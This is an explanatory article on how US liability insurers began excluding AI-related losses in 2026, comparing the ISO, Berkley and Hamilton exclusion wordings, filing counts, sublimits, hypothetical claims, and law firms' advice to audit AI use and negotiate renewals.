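# How businesses responded to AI liability exclusions in their 2026 insurance renewals

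## How business liability policies came to exclude AI

An AI exclusion is a clause in an insurance policy that removes cover for losses connected with artificial intelligence. These clauses became a standard option in US business liability insurance in January 2026, when new forms took effect from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts policy wording many US insurers use. A business whose insurer adds an AI exclusion can negotiate the wording, pass some of the risk to its AI suppliers, buy separate cover, keep the risk, or accept the clause and dispute the refusal if the insurer later rejects a claim. The sensible choice depends on what its policies covered before the exclusion.

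### What the policies pay for

Liability insurance pays for claims that other people bring against a business. Most larger firms hold several policies, because each covers only certain kinds of claim.

The standard liability policy for businesses is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, such as when a customer slips in a shop or a faulty heater burns down a house. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and misappropriation of advertising ideas, according to *The AI Coverage Gap*, a guide to the new exclusions by the law firm Lathrop GPM. A business may also hold umbrella or excess cover, which pays once a claim has used up the CGL policy's limit.

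Other policies cover claims that the CGL policy mostly leaves out. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays for claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it, such as a shareholder suit over misleading statements. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when professional advice or a technology service goes wrong and costs a client money. Employment practices liability insurance (EPLI) pays for claims by workers and job applicants, including discrimination claims. Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and network attacks, and usually covers some of the business's own costs as well as claims by others.

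A single AI failure can fall under more than one of these policies. According to *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a commentary for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, if a company overstates what its AI can do, the resulting investigation or securities claim may come under D&O and cyber policies. The firm places privacy claims over biometric technology under cyber, technology E&O or CGL cover, and losses from a failed logistics platform under cyber or property cover. The insurer Chubb gives a similar list in a guide for risk managers, and adds crime policies for fraud by impersonation and media policies for defamation. A business with an AI exclusion in one policy may therefore still be covered by another, but it cannot know until it has read all of its policies.

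The date that determines coverage also depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy, the usual form of CGL cover, pays for injury or damage that happens during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later. A claims-made policy, the usual form for D&O, E&O, EPLI and cyber, pays for claims first made during the policy period, even if the mistake came earlier (subject to any cut-off date in the policy). If an insurer adds an AI exclusion to an occurrence policy in 2026, an injury that happened in 2025 still falls under the 2025 policy, which may well have no such exclusion. Under a claims-made policy, the new exclusion can defeat a 2026 claim over work the business did in 2024. CGL cover is sold in both forms, and ISO wrote its exclusions for both, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", a trade association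 of independent insurance agents.

Liability insurance also pays for lawyers. Standard CGL policies give the insurer a duty to defend the business against any suit whose allegations might be covered, even one that turns out to have no merit. That defence may be all the business needs against a weak claim. If an exclusion plainly applies to the whole suit, the insurer doesn't have to defend the business or pay any damages.

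Insurers seldom write a business policy from scratch. They start from a standard form and attach endorsements, which are documents that add or remove cover. The new ISO exclusions are endorsements. Business policies usually run for a year, during which the insurer generally cannot cut cover on its own. But each renewal is a new contract, and the insurer may offer it with different endorsements.

### Silent AI and the reasons for ending it

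Before the exclusions, most business policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that CGL, professional and cyber policies absorbed AI losses because nothing in them ruled those losses out, a situation coverage lawyers call silent AI. A CGL policy covers bodily injury whatever the cause, unless an exclusion names that cause, so Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), of the law firm Hunton, treat AI as just another cause of loss. Another law firm, Fenwick, says a cyber policy could likewise pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and technology E&O cover for a software failure, but adds that this arrangement left it unclear how far cover extended as AI spread.

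When liability policies didn't mention AI, policyholders got cover for a new risk at the old price. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a February 2026 statement by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that commercial general liability (CGL) insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

AI risks are hard to price because insurers have little loss history. Fire underwriters can consult decades of records on warehouse fires. For AI systems that produce false content, CSIS can cite only scattered cases of very different sizes: CAD 812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for a deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and a defamation suit seeking $110 million from Google. The insurer Mosaic told the *Financial Times* that the outputs of large language models were too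 unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants and found that most answers were based on opinion, partly because insurers collected little data on AI use. CSIS regards this lack of information as the most basic obstacle. Businesses with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover, and an insurer that cannot identify them cannot charge them more.

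AI could also cause many claims at once. An insurer that pools fire risk can expect only a few customers to claim in any one year, because a warehouse fire in Ohio does not make one in Texas more likely. But a fault in a widely used AI model could affect every business that relies on it at the same time. CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. One fault can also lead to many claims against a single firm. Lyons gives the hypothetical example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole defective run before anyone notices, resulting in thousands of claims instead of one.

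In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, images and code) against nine criteria of insurability that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re set out in 1982. Generative AI failed three. CSIS gives two different lists of the three. Both include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but the third criterion is loss frequency in one list and average loss in the other. The two shared criteria correspond to the worries about simultaneous claims and about customers' unseen use of AI.

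Insurers seem to have been acting on a forecast of losses more than on losses they had already paid. The number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells AI cover, but many of those suits are not the kind that a CGL policy exists to cover. Patent infringement made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright infringement 11.2% (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). As late as October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

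Doyle's colleague Nick Studer also objected to broad exclusions, arguing that much AI risk is existing risk in a new form and that nobody will be able to separate the AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has an interest in broad cover. But Joe Lam, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters who are unsure of a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. Lam's argument is more persuasive for a firm that builds its product around generative AI than for one whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters. AI is a small part of what the second firm's insurer is covering, yet an exclusion could still take away cover for much else.

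Insurers had faced a similar problem with hacking and data breaches. Lyons recounts that about twenty years ago, they found that ordinary property and liability policies were covering cyber losses that nobody had priced. Businesses argued successfully that their policies paid for attacks because no clause excluded them, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies, a market that CSIS estimates took roughly 20 years to mature. Businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance when ISO addressed cyber risk in the CGL policy, Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. But for AI, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that restored the coverage contractors lost to the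 exclusions.

### How an exclusion reaches a policy

In the US, states regulate insurance. Insurers licensed by a state, known as admitted insurers, must generally file their policy forms with its insurance department. Most filings go through SERFF, an electronic system run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Firms such as the actuarial consultancy Milliman download the filings from SERFF for analysis. Some states require approval before an insurer uses a form. According to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, "file-and-use" laws let an insurer treat a form as approved if the state does not reject it within a set time.

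Surplus-lines insurers take on risks that admitted insurers decline. They can generally use new wording without filing it first, and their customers usually aren't protected by the state guarantee funds that pay claims when an admitted insurer fails. Big "I" reports that some surplus-lines insurers had excluded AI before the ISO forms took effect. It gives the example of W.R. Berkley, which introduced an absolute AI exclusion, one that applies to every kind of AI. According to Insurance Journal, Berkley designed the exclusion for policies including D&O and E&O.

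ISO drafts policy forms and files them with the states, and each insurer then decides whether to use them. PYMNTS cites an estimate that ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. According to Big "I", insurers had asked for a way to exclude generative AI. PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker 7/17/2025* (2025) records a 17 July 2025 ISO circular announcing that a set of general liability forms was going to the states, with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026. Insurers began filing within a month. By November the *Financial Times* was reporting requests for AI exclusions from AIG, Great American and Berkley, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The ISO forms took effect in January 2026.

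There are three generative AI exclusion forms for general liability. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) prints all three, and Verisk described the same three to Insurance Journal. CG 40 47 excludes generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B of the CGL policy, CG 40 48 excludes it from Coverage B alone, and CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed work. PYMNTS mentions only two forms, perhaps because only two attach to the CGL policy itself. The Trades Coverage report that Rosanes describes counts six, although his article names only these three. The higher count may include forms for other policies, such as umbrella cover, since Verisk's *Core Lines 2025 Year In Review Report* mentions generative AI endorsements for several lines of business. Verisk also planned to file a generative AI exclusion for the businessowners policy, a package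 for small firms, in the second half of 2026.

PropertyCasualty360 explains that ISO did not have generative AI in mind when it wrote its general liability products, and that the endorsements are meant to make this clear. But it also accepts that adding an endorsement will generally reduce cover, because no earlier wording specifically excluded losses from generative AI.

### Approvals and filings in 2026

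On 23 April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from business policies. Some of the exclusions had been taking effect since January. The insurers included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS.

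Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, put approvals much lower, at just over 41%, and outright disapprovals at under 1%, in a webinar that Big "I" summarised. Its data covered only 1 January to 21 April 2026, so many of the remaining filings were probably still waiting for a decision. The Information had also looked at a different group, large insurers' requests. Neither count suggests that regulators were much of an obstacle. Their reasons for rejecting AI exclusions included overly broad wording, a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI, an attempt to remove the duty to defend, and conflict with new state AI laws.

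The most detailed count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Using SERFF and Florida's separate I-File system, it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February, Rosanes reports, and 3,955 of the records concerned policies that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including CGL, umbrella, businessowners and E&O cover. Because records are counted by state, an insurer that files one form in 30 states can account for 30 of them. The count also omits surplus-lines insurers, whose exclusions would add to the total.

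Trades Coverage found records in 49 states, all but Minnesota, and in the District of Columbia. In early July, LaPorte (2026) had written in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers had won approval in all 50 states. The later count is based on a search of the filings themselves, so 49 is the safer number.

A filing in force permits an insurer to attach the exclusion to policies in the state where it was filed, but does not show that the insurer has done so. Rosanes (2026) cites the same 2,369 records but describes them as policies in the headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The number of policies could be far higher or lower, since an insurer with one approved form might add it to every renewal or to none. According to CSIS, AIG filed an exclusion and told regulators that claims over generative AI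 were likely to increase, but said that it had no current plans to use the exclusion. Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may save for high-risk customers.

The filings give businesses some idea of where to look for AI exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed them in 2026, by CSIS's count, but seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings that Insuraviews examined. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in that sample were for umbrella and excess policies. A business could therefore keep AI cover in its CGL policy but lose it in the umbrella or excess policy that the largest claims reach.

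In July 2026, Verisk's Lam told Insurance Journal that he could not yet say how many insurers had adopted the company's forms. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover to replace what they exclude, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Big "I" repeated his forecast. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, also expected rapid adoption but told Insurance Journal that insurers had reasons to hesitate. A broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and some insurers may prefer to keep the cover and charge more for it. She expected policyholders' buying decisions and bargaining at renewal to influence how far the exclusions spread.

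## What the AI exclusions say

An AI exclusion may remove cover for a few kinds of advertising claim, or for nearly everything a business does with software. How much it removes depends on which technology it applies to, how closely the loss must be connected to that technology, whose use of it counts, and whether an allegation of AI use is enough to trigger the exclusion. ISO's forms are short and leave much of this unspecified. Berkley's absolute exclusion is far longer and settles most of these points in the insurer's favour.

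### The ISO forms

Each ISO form has a short sentence that removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 47, as PropertyCasualty360 prints it, has one such sentence for Coverage A and another for Coverage B, while CG 40 48 has only the Coverage B sentence. A contractor with CG 40 48 keeps its cover if generative AI contributes to a wall collapse, but may lose cover if an AI-written advertisement defames a competitor. CG 35 08 applies the Coverage A sentence to separate cover for products and completed work.

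All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. Verisk said it had generally based this definition on ones from government bodies and state insurance commissioners. But Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, found no definition elsewhere that closely resembled it.

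The word "responses" could broaden the definition. A chatbot's answer is a response, but an insurer might argue that a credit model's score for a loan application is one too. Construction lawyers at Cohen Seglias warn in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* that the form may be broad enough to exclude claims involving any aspect of AI. But that reading would make the word "generative" redundant, and Verisk's Joe Lam told Gale that the company wrote the forms for generative AI because several insurers thought it presented unique risks, whereas businesses had used other AI for decades.

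The exclusion applies only to losses that "arise out of" generative AI, and US courts disagree about how much causation those words require. Gallagher, an insurance broker, tells construction firms that an insurer may have grounds to dispute a claim if generative AI played any part in causing the loss, even if staff checked and approved the AI's output. Gallagher and the law firm Fenwick both describe the ISO form as excluding losses "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI, but the text that PropertyCasualty360 prints does not include "or attributable to". A policy with those words probably uses the insurer's own exclusion, so commentary on the ISO form may not apply to it.

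The ISO forms exclude injury arising out of generative AI, whoever was running it. They don't contain the word "use" or otherwise limit the exclusion to the insured's own AI. Gallagher thinks the exclusion may apply even if only a vendor or consultant used the AI. According to Big "I", presenters from Insuraviews, which tracks filings, predicted a "broad sweep" at claim time because the definitions in this year's filings don't separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys.

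The forms also lack the words "actual or alleged". ISO used those words in a human trafficking exclusion it filed in the same batch. That exclusion applies to trafficking "committed by anyone" and also names negligent hiring, training and supervision. A policyholder could argue that ISO knew how to write a wider exclusion and chose a narrower one for AI.

The ISO wording omits "alleged", which would matter if a customer blamed an injury on a shop's AI system and the trial showed that no AI was involved. The insurer might refuse to defend the suit, because that duty usually depends on what the plaintiff alleges. But it would have trouble refusing to pay the judgment, because the injury did not arise out of generative AI. An exclusion for "alleged" AI use could let the insurer refuse both.

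### Berkley's absolute exclusion and Hamilton's wording

Berkley wrote its exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies (the last covers claims over how a business runs its employee benefit plans). *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by lawyers at Hunton in National Law Review, reproduces the text. The exclusion removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" a long list of matters in four categories.

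The longest head is for the "actual or alleged" use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". It includes:

- making or distributing content with AI
- failing to detect content that a third party made with AI
- having inadequate AI policies or training, or none
- breaching a legal duty over AI
- selling, providing or using a product or service that incorporates AI
- promises by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent

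Under this part of the exclusion, an accountant who has never used AI could lose cover for accepting a forged bank statement that a client made with an image generator. A dispute like the one over Air Canada's chatbot would also be excluded. The exclusion lists a lack of AI policies as well as the use of AI, so a firm cannot avoid it by ignoring AI.

The remaining categories apply even if nobody used AI. They cover statements about AI, breaches of laws that regulate AI or disclosures about it, and demands that the company investigate or respond to AI risks. The statements include a company's assessment of threats from competitors. If a publisher told investors that AI rivals did not threaten its sales, and sales then collapsed, the exclusion would apply to a shareholder suit over that statement.

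Berkley's definition of AI is much wider than ISO's. It includes "any machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as recommendations, predictions or decisions. Gale traced this to a definition that the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, agreed on in 2023 for use in legislation and regulation. Other provisions in a regulation can limit a broad definition to the systems that matter, but Berkley's exclusion has no such limits, and Gale noted that even a statistical model might qualify. Policyholder lawyers at Pillsbury also argued, in Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, that a literal reading could include machine assistance that companies have relied on for years.

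Hunton's lawyers went further and doubted that brokers, risk managers, claims handlers or judges could understand the definition. That seems overstated, since courts often deal with technical definitions and can hear experts. A bigger problem for policyholders is that the definition covers a lot of ordinary software. Spam filters, fraud alerts and demand forecasts all produce predictions or decisions from their input.

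Insurers have also added absolute AI exclusions to policies other than the three types Berkley's exclusion applies to. Lathrop GPM and Fenwick both report them in employment practices liability insurance (EPLI), under which claims over biased hiring software would otherwise be made.

Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion covers a narrower range of technology but requires less of a connection between the technology and the claim. Its wording, as Policyholder Pulse quotes it, applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the use of generative AI. Hamilton defines generative AI as systems that produce text, imagery, audio or synthetic data in response to a user's prompts. Its non-exhaustive list of examples names ChatGPT, Bard (which Google renamed Gemini in 2024), Midjourney and DALL-E. The words "in any way involving" do not refer to cause, so read literally, they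 could exclude a claim whose only connection to AI is that an employee used a generative AI tool to draft an email about it.

| | ISO CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08 | Berkley | Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | CGL; separate products and completed operations cover | D&O, E&O and fiduciary | Liability policies |
| Technology | Systems that learn from data and can create content or responses | Any system that infers outputs from its input, generative or not | Systems that produce content from a user's prompts |
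| Link | Injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI | Claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI use, statements about AI, AI laws or demands over AI risk | Claim "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" use of generative AI |
| Whose use counts | No user named | Any person or entity | No user named in the words Policyholder Pulse quotes |
| Is an allegation enough? | No mention of alleged use | Yes | No mention of alleged use in the words Policyholder Pulse quotes |

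### Other definitions, and AI agents

Some insurers have drafted definitions that are hard to apply to any technology. Gale found that Cincinnati added a phrase about synthetic content to the end of the OECD's broad definition, which appears to narrow it to generative AI even though the defined term is still "artificial intelligence". Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content an AI tool produces rather than the tool itself.

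These were early filings, from 2025, and Gale doubted that many policies contained their wording yet. More recent definitions seem to be converging. The Insuraviews presenters said the definitions in the filings they examined in early 2026 aligned with ISO's language. But they said more insurers were also writing their own definitions, some of which named large language models, image generators and autonomous agents.

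ISO does not appear to have filed a separate exclusion for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as sending payments or changing records with little supervision. In its account of its 2025 filings and plans for 2026, Verisk lists generative AI exclusions for businessowners and farm policies but none for agents. It also did not mention one when it described the AI forms to Insurance Journal in July 2026. If ISO is drafting such a form, the draft may be in Verisk's Forms Incubator, a library of draft wording for insurers. The library includes drafts that Verisk plans to file, is still developing or has no plans to file.

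ISO may not need a separate form for most agents. Many run on large language models, which create content and responses, so CG 40 47 could already exclude injuries they cause. An agent that pays the wrong supplier usually causes only a financial loss, which a CGL policy does not cover.

### Four test claims

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of a claim, not the technology behind it. A discrimination claim tends to go to EPLI whether a manager or a computer rejected the applicant. AI exclusions instead depend on the technology. A business therefore has to check whether a policy would cover the claim at all before it considers the exclusion. The four invented claims below show how much the answers vary.

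A contractor uses a generative AI tool in 2026 to work out how much steel a parking deck needs. The figure is too low, the crew builds to it, and in 2028 the deck cracks and concrete falls on the cars below. Engineers blame both the shortage of steel and poor workmanship.

A CGL policy would normally cover the damage to the cars under Coverage A, though usually not the cost of redoing the contractor's own bad work. If it is an occurrence policy, the wording in force in 2028 applies. CG 40 48 would make no difference, because it applies only to Coverage B. CG 40 47 probably gives the insurer a good argument for denying the claim. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage told Rosanes that the exclusion could apply when a contractor used AI for one estimate and did the rest of the job without it.

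It is uncertain whether the exclusion would apply, because the form does not specify how large a part AI must play when a loss has several causes. The facts may also help the contractor. Some estimating software only measures drawings and may not count as generative AI. If the AI estimate was used only to price the bid, and an engineer separately specified the steel, the estimate did not cause the cracks.

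The deck's owner might also sue over lost parking income and blame the contractor's design services. That claim could go to an E&O policy. If that policy had Berkley's exclusion, the contractor would almost certainly have no cover, since the exclusion applies to any service that incorporates AI. Hamilton's exclusion would probably apply too, provided the tool was generative.

A lender turns down a loan applicant because a scoring model from 2012 rates them as high risk. The model predicts defaults from past loans and doesn't generate text or images. The applicant sues for discrimination.

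The ISO forms hardly matter here because the applicant has no bodily injury or property damage, and Coverage B does not normally list lending discrimination as an offence. Some EPLI policies cover claims by customers, but the lender would more likely claim under its E&O policy. If that policy has Berkley's exclusion, the insurer can fairly argue that it applies because a scoring model infers predictions from its input. The lender's best reply might be that its software infers nothing because it only adds up points under fixed rules that people wrote.

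Hamilton's exclusion should not apply, because the model is not generative. Gale observed that exclusions for generative AI alone would not necessarily apply to biased lending or hiring software. But if the lender had used ChatGPT to write the refusal letter, the insurer might argue that the claim "involved" generative AI.

How broadly ISO's word "responses" applies would matter more if an older model caused a physical injury. For example, a forklift might fail to stop for a pedestrian while relying on a vision system that was trained on images but cannot create them.

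A customer slips on a wet floor in a shop and breaks a wrist. The manager then uses a chatbot to write the incident report.

This is an ordinary Coverage A claim, and CG 40 47 should not affect it. The customer was hurt before anyone used AI, so the injury cannot have arisen out of the report. Berkley's exclusion is written for policies that do not usually cover injuries like a broken wrist. Hamilton's exclusion could apply if it appears in the shop's general liability policy, because it excludes *claims* that involve generative AI, and the report may well be evidence in this one. The wording allows that reading, although a court might find it absurd.

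Small changes to the facts would make CG 40 47 relevant again. If the chatbot wrongly wrote that the customer had staged the fall, and the shop sent the report to others, the customer might sue for defamation. That claim falls under Coverage B, and the injury would come from the AI's text. Or the report might wrongly attribute the fall to the customer's shoes instead of a leaking freezer, so that nobody fixed the freezer and a second customer fell. Rosanes describes a white paper that raises a similar danger for companies that use AI to investigate workplace accidents. The law firm Reed Smith wrote it with Haven Safety AI, which sells an AI investigation platform.

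A software company might tell investors that AI does most of its work when people in a call centre actually do it. If a news report reveals this and the share price drops, shareholders may sue. Lawyers call this kind of misleading claim "AI washing".

The claim belongs under D&O insurance, as Jones Day notes, and a CGL policy would not cover the shareholders' financial losses with or without an ISO form. Berkley's exclusion bars coverage because it names statements about the use of AI in the business, and it applies even if the company proves that it had hardly any AI. A Hunton article in the National Law Review predicted that insurers would use the clause first in suits of this kind.

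Hamilton's wording would be more open to dispute because it requires the claim to involve the *use* of generative AI, and these shareholders are complaining that the company did not use it.

### Sublimits

An insurer can also cover an AI risk but limit what it pays with a sublimit, a cap on one kind of loss that is lower than the policy's overall limit. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that QBE and Beazley had drafted sublimits or similar restrictions for cyber policies. One of the risks was LLMjacking, in which criminals break into a company's large language model account and run up charges. According to Life Insurance International, a QBE cyber policy with a $5 million limit would pay only about $250,000, or 5%, for LLMjacking. A business left with a $1 million bill would have to pay at least $750,000 itself.

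QBE (2025), by contrast, described its LLMjacking protection as new cover when it announced it in July 2025, along with cover for fines, penalties and defence costs under AI regulations. The broker Assured (2026) lists regulatory fines linked to AI misuse among the risks for which insurers are introducing sublimits. If such a sublimit applies to defence costs as well as fines, legal fees may use up much of it before the regulator imposes any fine.

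Both descriptions of QBE's terms can be accurate, depending on the rest of the policy. If the ordinary cyber wording would not have covered stolen AI usage, the business has gained $250,000 of cover. If it would have covered the loss up to the full $5 million, naming and capping the risk has removed most of that cover. Godlieb, a market participant, said in Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that some insurers avoid detailed AI wording because naming particular AI risks can unintentionally narrow cover elsewhere in the policy.

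The Geneva Association found that AI cover added to existing policies typically comes with sublimits or conditions. A business that sees "AI coverage" on its renewal quote therefore needs to check the dollar figure and any wording elsewhere that stops the main limit from applying.

### Narrowing without an exclusion

A policy can lose AI cover even if no page is titled "exclusion". Fenwick calls this "quiet" erosion. The insurer may change its base form (the main policy document), redefine a term the cover depends on, or narrow a carve-back, which is wording inside an exclusion that restores some cover.

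An E&O policy can give an insurer grounds to deny claims for AI errors without mentioning AI. For example, an insurer might change the definition of the "professional services" a policy covers from services the firm provides to services its *employees* perform. The policy would still cover an accountant's error on a tax return. But if the firm's software prepared and filed the return without human review, the insurer could argue that no employee performed the service.

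This kind of change can also weaken the business's position if it disputes a refused claim. In US coverage disputes, the policyholder generally has to show that a claim fits the cover, while the insurer has to show that an exclusion removes it. An insurer that narrows the definition of the cover, rather than adding an exclusion, therefore shifts the burden of proof to the policyholder.

Nobody seems to know how common quiet narrowing is. Fenwick relies on reports from unnamed people in the market and gives no count, and counting filed exclusions by title would miss revised definitions. According to the National Law Review, the *Betterley Report*, a survey of cyber insurance, identified at least three insurers with specific AI definitions or terms in June 2025, while most others had not revised their policies. By November 2026 the practice was familiar enough for Insurance Journal's Academy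 of Insurance to offer a class on how insurers outside the ISO system were revising definitions, exclusions and coverage provisions for AI.

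## What law firms advised in April 2026, beginning with an audit of AI use

In April 2026, several US law firms that represent policyholders published advice on AI exclusions, mostly in short articles for risk managers and company lawyers. Most firms told businesses to read their renewal terms and try to change bad wording. Fewer told them to begin by finding out where they use AI, though a business has to know which of its activities an exclusion would leave uninsured before it can respond.

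### Jones Day's commentary

Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* appeared on the legal site Mondaq on 10 April 2026. The firm mainly argues that many AI losses are familiar losses involving new technology, so ordinary policies should pay for them. Besides the D&O, cyber and property examples described earlier, it says CGL or product liability insurance should cover accidents involving autonomous vehicles, and EPLI or D&O insurance should cover discrimination by a hiring tool. The vehicle example fits manufacturers better than operators, because CGL policies normally exclude accidents involving the insured's own vehicles.

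Honigman is less confident than Jones Day. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, its undated article for companies that buy technology, argues that traditional policies mostly don't cover liabilities peculiar to AI. It says CGL policies typically exclude technology-related professional services, and cyber policies concentrate on data breaches rather than on systems that perform badly. The two firms are largely describing different losses. Jones Day's examples are harms that the policies already name, such as a crash or a discriminatory hiring decision. Honigman is more concerned with tools that give wrong answers, which often cost someone money without causing injury or property damage.

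Jones Day then warns that this traditional cover may disappear at the next renewal. It expects many insurers to adopt the ISO exclusion and fears insurers will use broad wording to deny ordinary claims in which AI played only an incidental part. It bases this on how insurers treated pollution and cyber risks, and doesn't cite an AI claim that an insurer has denied.

Jones Day advises businesses to start by finding out how they use AI, and whether each use is incidental or a core function. At renewal, they should look for new or wider AI exclusions and try to remove them or narrow them with clearer definitions and carve-backs. They may also consider AI-specific cover, which the firm says is beginning to appear in technology E&O, cyber and standalone policies. If an insurer later denies a claim by reading an exclusion too broadly, the business should contest the denial.

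### What the other firms added

Haynes Boone and Pillsbury each published an article on 13 April with the main title "AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies". Haynes Boone gave the shorter advice, which was to negotiate before the policy starts and examine any denial closely afterwards. It also quoted an unnamed insurer's exclusion for claims "in any way involving" actual or alleged use of generative AI "by the insured". The phrase "by the insured" limits that exclusion, whereas Berkley's applies to AI use by anyone.

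Pillsbury's article, on its blog Policyholder Pulse, is mostly about how to argue for cover after a denial. But it also recommends two things a business can do earlier: be careful about what it tells insurers in applications, and check policies from previous years, which may cover a current lawsuit and contain no AI exclusion.

*Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal*, by Bennett and Corson, two lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, gave the fullest advice on auditing. Bloomberg Law first published the article, which was online by February. A copy from United Policyholders, a non-profit that helps insurance customers, is dated 15 April. The law firm Jenner & Block summarised similar advice in February, from an article that its partner David Kroeger wrote for Law360. Businesses with renewals early in the year therefore had some guidance before April.

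On 28 April, Buchalter's *AI Insurance Coverage* (2026) recommended that businesses check their policies before adopting an AI system, because using it might affect or even void their existing cover.

The table compares the four main articles with two others that advised businesses to check their contracts with AI vendors.

| Firm | Audit AI use | Negotiate wording | Take care with applications | Check vendor contracts | Consider AI-specific cover | Contest denials |
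|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones Day, 10 April | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Haynes Boone, 13 April | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pillsbury (Policyholder Pulse), 13 April | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lowenstein (Bennett and Corson), by February | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lathrop GPM, undated | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olshan (Crawford), 15 May | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

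None of the April articles, including Jones Day's, discusses vendor indemnities. In *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, published on 15 May, Crawford (2026) told businesses to check their contracts with AI vendors and customers for gaps in indemnity. Lathrop GPM gave similar advice in an undated guide that cites an executive order of 11 December 2025. Honigman focused mainly on vendor contracts.

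The broker Aon had already recommended vendor risk management and contractual limits on liability in 2023. On 16 April 2026 the legal training company BARBRI held a webinar on AI exclusions, and its programme included what happens when a vendor's AI causes the loss.

Jones Day, Haynes Boone, Pillsbury and Lowenstein all earn fees from policyholders' disputes with insurers, so they have reason to make exclusions sound alarming and denials sound worth fighting. Haynes Boone mentions that it helps dozens of clients a year negotiate policy terms, and ends its advice by offering to evaluate denied claims. The firms' warnings about how insurers will behave are still predictions. In July, Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet shown how insurers and courts would interpret the exclusions.

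The advice to audit AI use depends less on those predictions, because the results are useful even if no insurer ever relies on an exclusion. A business can also do most of the audit with its own staff and its broker.

### The five steps of an audit

None of the firms sets out a complete procedure, but their advice can be combined into one:

1. List every use of AI, including AI inside software from vendors.
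2. Mark each use as incidental or core.
3. Imagine the claims it could cause.
4. Find the policy that would pay for each claim.
5. Read that policy's exclusions and definitions.

Bennett and Corson say that a business needs to know who is using AI in every part of its operations, how, and for what purpose, and should keep an up-to-date list. Fenwick says that a company might not think of some uses as AI projects, such as employees using public tools to summarise contracts, draft code, analyse customer data or screen job applicants.

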